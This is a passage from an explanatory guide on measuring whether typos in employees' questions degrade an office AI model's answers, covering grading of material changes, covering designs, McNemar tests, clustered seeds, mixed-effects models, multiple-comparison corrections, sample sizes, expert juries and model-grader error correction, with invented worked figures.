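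| Part of the reply | Material change | Not material |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tells the employee to wait for the receipt | Writes "hand in" for "submit" |
| Deadline | Omits it or gives a later one | Gives the correct date in place of "5 working days" |
| Destination | Names another office or none | Writes "Finance" for "the Finance Office" |
| Certainty | Turns "must submit" into "may want to submit" | Adds "please" |
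| Tone | Scolds the employee for losing the receipt | Sounds slightly warmer |
| Length | Drops any required point | Uses 27 fewer words and keeps every point |

Tests of tone need a threshold for how large a change matters, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough replies. A tester might decide that an average change of less than half a point on a five-point scale is too small to matter. The 0.08-point rise in encouragement would then count as detectable but not material. A single insulting reply should count separately, since an average could hide it.

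*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 36 medical students who answered the same three care questions. No student saw two versions of one case, so none could spot what had changed. The models' advice shifted more than the students' when the patient's gender or style of writing changed, though the study did not test typos. Even on unedited cases, the students agreed with one another only moderately. An office tester should therefore ask several colleagues what advice they would give, and accept more than one answer where they reasonably differ.

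The tester then compares the reply to each correctly spelled question with a second reply to the same question and with the reply to the misspelled version. The figures below are invented and cover 100 questions about Form T-12.

| Compared with the first clean reply | Materially worse | Materially better | No material change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| Misspelled question | 9 | 5 | 86 |
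| Extra changes | +6 | +2 | −8 |

Typos produced eight extra material changes, six of them for the worse. As with right-or-wrong answers, the tester should report changes for the better and for the worse separately. The tester should also decide in advance how many extra harmful changes are acceptable, with a lower limit where bad advice could do serious harm.

Graders should not know which replies came from the misspelled question. The graduate-school researchers hid the question altogether, but graders who can't see the question can't judge whether the advice fits the user. Showing the clean question beside every reply lets them judge the fit without revealing the typo. The tester should also remove remarks such as "I assume you mean receipt" from the graded copy, because they reveal the typo, and record them separately.

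## Sample size, scoring and statistical analysis

If an assistant correctly answers 86 per cent of clean questions and 79 per cent of misspelled ones, typos may be lowering its score. To judge whether they are, the tester needs to know how many question pairs the scores come from, how much the answers vary without typos, and how reliable the scoring is. The tester first has to choose which combinations of factor levels to test.

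### Choosing combinations of levels

O'Brien's typo row has 63 combinations of levels, or cells, with up to three typos. A full factorial design that also includes both directions of a relation and five levels of jargon (none and her four kinds) has 630 cells. With 30 seed items in each cell, the tester would need 18,900 changed questions.

A covering design has fewer cells but includes every pair of levels at least once. The typo row needs only 21 cells, because seven types and three criticality levels form 21 pairs. The table shows one such plan, with the number of typos in each cell.

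| Typo type | Random word | Stop word | Key term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Linguistic | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Phonetic | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keyboard flub | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Autocorrect | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Random | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues (2022), in *High-quality Conversational Systems*, recommend covering designs for testing chatbots and include spelling mistakes among the variations. They cite evidence that testing all pairs of settings typically finds 47 to 97 per cent of a program's bugs. An ordinary bug usually appears whenever the program receives the combination of settings that triggers it, but an assistant may fail on only a tenth of the questions for a given combination, so each combination needs many questions.

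The smaller plan also makes some effects impossible to separate. Every keyboard typo in a key term appears with two other typos, so if the assistant does badly in those cases, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the type of typo, the word it appears in or the number of typos. Such a result may involve an interaction, which is the amount by which a joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

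Fully describing the 63 cells takes 63 numbers: 1 for the overall average, 10 for the separate effects of the three factors, 28 for interactions between two factors, and 24 for interactions among all three. Twenty-one cell averages are too few to estimate even the 39 numbers that remain when the three-factor interactions are left out. They are enough to estimate the ten separate effects if the interactions are small.

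Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested that assumption for other features of a prompt. They combined three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency on 164 programming problems, and calculated

> interaction = actual score − (plain score + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

For GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the separate effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted a score of 85.4 per cent. The actual score was 73.2 per cent, an interaction of −12.2 points. The researchers describe this as degradation, but the model scored 73.8 per cent with the plain prompt, so the combination lowered its score by only 0.6 points. JSON and urgency had each raised the score on their own, and those gains disappeared when the researchers combined all three factors.

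The prediction also depends heavily on the plain score, which is used to calculate all three effects. If chance had made the plain score three points too low, every prediction would be six points too high. For this model, all eight combinations scored below their predictions, but they share the same plain score, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. The newer GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern.

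An office tester can use the 21-cell plan to look for problems and add a small full factorial for combinations users are likely to produce, such as a typo and an acronym in one question. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many seeds as detecting a simple drop of the same size, because it requires comparing four scores instead of two.

### Four measures for one set of pairs

Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs, each from a different seed, with one typo in a key term. The figures are invented.

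| | Typo version right | Typo version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| Clean version wrong | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

Four measures summarise different aspects of this table.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy − typo accuracy | 86% − 79% = 7 points |
| Relative drop | Accuracy drop / clean accuracy | 7 / 86 = 8.1% |
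| Flip rate | Pairs with exactly one right answer / all pairs | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Seeds with every version right / all seeds | 150 / 200 = 75% |

The relative drop depends on the starting point. A fall from 20 to 13 per cent is also 7 points, but the relative drop is 35 per cent.

The flip rate is the same as the U score in the FLUKE study, so it doesn't measure harm. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model with compressed versions of itself. One version flipped 8.7 per cent of the scores without losing accuracy, while another flipped 9.0 per cent and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, too large a drop to attribute to chance on about 25,000 questions.

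Worst-case accuracy falls as the tester adds versions, even if the added versions are no harder. If an assistant has an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each version correctly, it will answer all eight versions of a seed correctly only 66 per cent of the time. The tester should therefore state the number of versions and compare the result with that from the same number of repeat runs.

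### Could the drop be chance?

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that flipped. The other 170 pairs had the same result in both versions, so they don't show which version is harder. If the typos had no effect, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

> p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

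where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 30. Harmless typos would thus produce a split this uneven in about 16 of every 1,000 such tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 172 right answers out of 200 with 158 out of 200, as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. That test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant. It allows for the chance that one set contained easier questions, which can't happen here because both versions use the same seeds. Matching the questions at random would produce about 58 flips on average, but there were only 30.

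The interval for the drop shows how large the effect might be. With drop d, flip rate f and N pairs, the formula that Kübler and colleagues derive for the variance gives

> standard error = √[(f − d²) / N] = √[(0.15 − 0.07²) / 200] = 2.7 points
>
> 95% interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 2.7 = 1.7 to 12.3 points

The unpaired interval is wider, from −0.4 to 14.4 points, and includes zero.

The choice of formula can also decide whether a borderline result is significant. Jadhav and colleagues compared JSON output alone with JSON combined with an expert persona and moderate urgency. Their figures imply that GPT-4o-mini solved 18 problems only in the first condition and 8 only in the second. The approximate formula in their methods section gives a p-value just under 0.05, while the exact test gives 0.076, the value they report. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluation results,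 uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 flips. On a computer, the exact test is quick enough to use for any office test.

Kübler and colleagues test only for a drop in score. When the score has fallen, this one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test. An office tester can do the same if a gain would not change the decision, but needs to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results.

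A non-significant drop does not prove that typos are harmless, because the test may have been too small. The tester can claim that they are harmless only if the whole interval lies below a limit set in advance. If the office can tolerate a drop of 5 points, the interval of 1.7 to 12.3 is inconclusive, since the true drop could be acceptable or more than twice the limit.

### Finding the flips that typos did not cause

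Suppose the tester also runs each clean question a second time, with these results:

| Compared with the first clean run | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 9 | 9 | 9% |
| Typo version | 22 | 8 | 15% |
| Difference | +13 | −1 | +6 points |

In the repeat run, the assistant changed 18 results with no change in the wording, so many of the 30 flips in the typo test would probably have happened without the typos. The random flips cancelled out, so the net loss of 14 right answers remains. McNemar's test already allows for flips in both directions, so the repeat run does not change its p-value. The repeat run does show that the flip rate of 15 per cent greatly overstates the effect of the typos.

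When Kübler and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness from a Llama model's choice of words and ran the model twice with identical commands, 1.3 per cent of its scores still flipped. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8 per cent, because small rounding errors can lead to a different answer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against turning off the randomness in an assistant's answers just to get steadier scores. Without it, the assistant may always get right a question it had answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, and always get wrong one it had answered correctly 40 per cent of the time. The score then measures the assistant under different settings from those people use.

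The totals do not show which seeds the typos affected. To find out, the tester has to run both versions of a seed several times:

| Seed | Clean version right | Typo version right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The typo caused most of the failures |
| B | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Unclear; a gap this large arises by chance about one time in five |
| C | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | The answer is unstable with or without the typo |

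If the clean version succeeds in all ten runs, the typo version has to fail at least five times for the difference to be significant. An unstable seed needs more runs, about 40 of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60 to 30 per cent.

When a test repeats each seed several times, the tester calculates the share of right answers for each version of the seed, subtracts one share from the other, and averages the differences across seeds. Two hundred pairs with ten runs each still count as 200 pairs. Treating them as 2,000 would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

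### Pairs that share a seed

O'Brien requires trials with right-or-wrong scores to be independent, so that earlier questions don't influence later ones, and interchangeable, which testers achieve by controlling the factors.

Even with a new session for each question, results can still depend on one another if they share a seed. Suppose the 200 pairs came from only 40 seeds, with five misspelled versions of each. If the search struggles to find the rule behind one seed, all five versions are likely to fail together. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

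> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pairs per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples, so the 200 pairs are worth about 67 independent ones. The interval for the seven-point drop widens to between −2 and 16 points, and the drop is no longer significant. If the tester also compares all five versions with a single clean run, one unlucky clean answer affects five pairs.

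Miller found that the standard error for one model on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, almost doubled when corrected for dependence between related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, may have the same problem because it applies the exact McNemar test to individual tokens, and tokens from the same sentence are probably not independent.

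One remedy is to resample whole seeds, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question:

1. Draw 40 seeds at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs that belong to each.
2. Calculate the accuracy drop for this sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the drops.

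O'Brien's second condition is stricter than a paired test requires. The seeds can differ greatly in difficulty, because each misspelled question is compared with its own clean version. But the seeds still have to represent the questions that employees ask. A test built only on travel rules gives a narrow interval for travel questions but is weak evidence about questions on pay.

### Mixed-effects models

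A mixed-effects model can analyse several factors together while allowing for shared seeds. For typos and acronyms, it might be

> log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × typo + β₂ × acronym + β₃ × typo × acronym + uₛ

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and "typo" and "acronym" are 1 if the question contains one and 0 if it doesn't. The β values are fixed effects, which apply to every question, and β₃ is the interaction between typo and acronym. The random effect uₛ is how much easier or harder seed s is than average. The model assumes the uₛ values follow a normal distribution.

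The fixed effects describe changes in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the 200-pair example, a model with typos as its only factor would estimate that a typo multiplies the odds by about 8/22, or 0.36. That would lower the assistant's accuracy from 90 to 77 per cent on one seed, but only from 99 to 97 per cent on an easier one. The tester should therefore convert the estimates to percentages before reporting them.

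Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, recommend mixed-effects models for benchmark results, partly because they also estimate how difficult each question is. Defence testers already use these models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives the example of a system whose performance varies from day to day. Including a random effect for each day lets the results apply beyond the few days of testing. The estimates can be unstable when there are few seeds or nearly all answers are right, so the tester should compare them with the simple paired results.

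### Testing many levels at once

If a tester runs 63 tests and the typos have no effect, about three will still be significant at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 96 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶³).

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent. The tester sorts the m results from the smallest p to the largest, then compares the first with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The first result that misses its limit, and every result after it, counts as non-significant. With invented results for five comparisons:

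| Comparison | p | Limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Typo | 0.016 | 0.0125 | No |
| Reversed relation | 0.030 | 0.0167 | No |
| Synonym | 0.210 | 0.025 | No |
| Niche definition | 0.480 | 0.050 | No |

The typo result was significant on its own but isn't when corrected as one of five comparisons. The tester therefore needs to decide in advance which comparisons to correct together. For example, *IRTIQA* (2026), a study of AI agents in English and Urdu, groups the three language comparisons within each combination of system, dataset and measure, and corrects each group separately.

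A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's best single-constraint result with its worst three-constraint result and found a p of 0.004. Picking the highest and lowest scores after the test makes a large difference likely, so this value is weaker evidence than it appears. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on about 14,000 exam questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

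For a first search through 63 cells, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction may suit an office better. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it misses fewer real problems. The tester can then retest the flagged cells with new seeds.

Combining all the cells into one test avoids the correction for multiple tests but can hide a problem in a single cell. For one compressed Llama model, Kübler and colleagues found a p-value of 0.21 when they pooled six sets of questions, and 0.014 when they used a test designed to detect a large drop in just one of them.

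### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs depends on the smallest drop worth detecting and on the flip rate. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to right-or-wrong pairs with one run of each version, becomes

> N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of size d (the power of the test). The table gives approximate numbers of pairs, each from its own seed. The exact test needs slightly more pairs.

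| Smallest drop to detect | 10% flip rate | 15% flip rate | 30% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 110 | 230 |
| 7 points | 150 | 230 | 470 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,610 |

The example's 200 pairs were therefore slightly too few. If the true drop is 7 points and the flip rate is 15 per cent, a test of that size would miss the drop about one time in four. A small pilot with repeat runs can be used to estimate the flip rate.

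A factorial plan does not need these numbers in every cell. With 33 pairs in each of the 21 cells, the total is 693, and each criticality level has 231, enough to detect a seven-point drop for key terms at a flip rate of 15 per cent. Each typo type has only 99 pairs, enough to detect a drop of just over 10 points. The tester needs more pairs to show that typos do more harm in key terms than in stop words, because both drops are uncertain.

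More runs per question also help, up to a point. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between answers usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many runs. An office with few rules can therefore gain a lot from repeat runs. But extra runs can't make up for a narrow choice of rules, so new seeds are better when available.

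Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with some added randomness on about 12,000 questions, and the results for nearly half never changed. Without those questions, the test still caught 86 to 89 per cent of the flips that compression caused. This method suits typo tests less well, because a typo's effect is easiest to see on questions the assistant always answers correctly. Removing those questions would also make the drop in accuracy look larger than it is for ordinary users.

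### Expert juries

These calculations depend on correct scores. A program can check whether a reply names the Finance Office, but scoring a recommendation about a lost receipt takes judgement. O'Brien considers a model grader suitable for simple recall questions with exactly one correct answer, and prefers a jury of subject-matter experts for summaries, reasoning and ambiguous questions. She cites two published studies of news summaries as templates for a jury but gives no figures on how well experts agree.

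Simple agreement can be misleading when most replies are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each accept 80 per cent of replies and agree on 90 per cent. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so κ is 0.69. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

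Three experts who each judge 90 per cent of replies correctly would reach the right majority decision 97 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Voting won't correct an error that all three make, such as forgetting that the office's working week ends on Thursday. The experts should therefore have the relevant rules at hand and score separately before they discuss disagreements.

### Model graders

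O'Brien warns that a model grader makes mistakes too, so its score depends on both the assistant's accuracy and its own. If a is the assistant's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

> measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

With s = 95 per cent and t = 85 per cent, the true scores of 86 and 79 per cent become 83.8 and 78.2. The drop shrinks from 7 points to 5.6.

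The error is worse if the grader treats the two versions differently. Replies to misspelled questions might repeat the typo or use unusual words, and the grader might accept only 90 per cent of the correct ones. Even if the assistant's true accuracy stayed at 86 per cent, the grader alone would lower the measured score from 83.8 to 79.5 per cent.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes in wording affect a grader. Qwen 2.5, a model with 72 billion parameters, marked pupils' short answers to science questions using a reference answer. Its marks agreed with human marks in 76 per cent of cases with two categories, correct and incorrect (κ = 0.51), and in 57 per cent with five (κ = 0.34).

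The researchers then altered the pupils' answers. Typos, scanning errors and added irrelevant words made the grader less accurate, while paraphrases had little effect or helped slightly. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most.

The study's examples suggest that some of this harm came from bad synonyms. In one, the program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", and the grader was right to reject it. In another, the replacements turned a correct answer about the hardness of topaz into nearly meaningless text. The grader rejected that too, but reported that the pupil had named quartz, which the answer never mentioned. The study therefore shows that synonym replacement can distort a grader's scores, but not how much valid synonyms would distort them.

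The grader also sometimes gave credit for missing content. When the researchers replaced pupils' answers with the single word "solution", it marked 4.6 per cent as correct and 5 per cent as partly correct. In one case it praised an explanation about the mass of two liquids that the pupil had never given. An office grader with the T-12 rule in its prompt could similarly credit the assistant with a deadline that its reply left out.

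Running the grader several times helps only a little and is a poor substitute for a panel of graders. The researchers ran theirs ten times on each answer and kept only the marks on which all ten runs agreed. Those marks were 81.1 per cent accurate in separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and people had to mark the remaining 14 per cent of answers.

To correct for a grader's errors, the tester has experts mark a random sample of replies from each version and estimates s and t separately for clean and misspelled questions. The formula then gives the true accuracy:

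> a = (measured accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If the experts mark 100 answers as right and the grader accepts 95 of them, the true value of s could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. The interval for the corrected drop has to account for this uncertainty, so it will be wider than the interval from the grader's scores alone.
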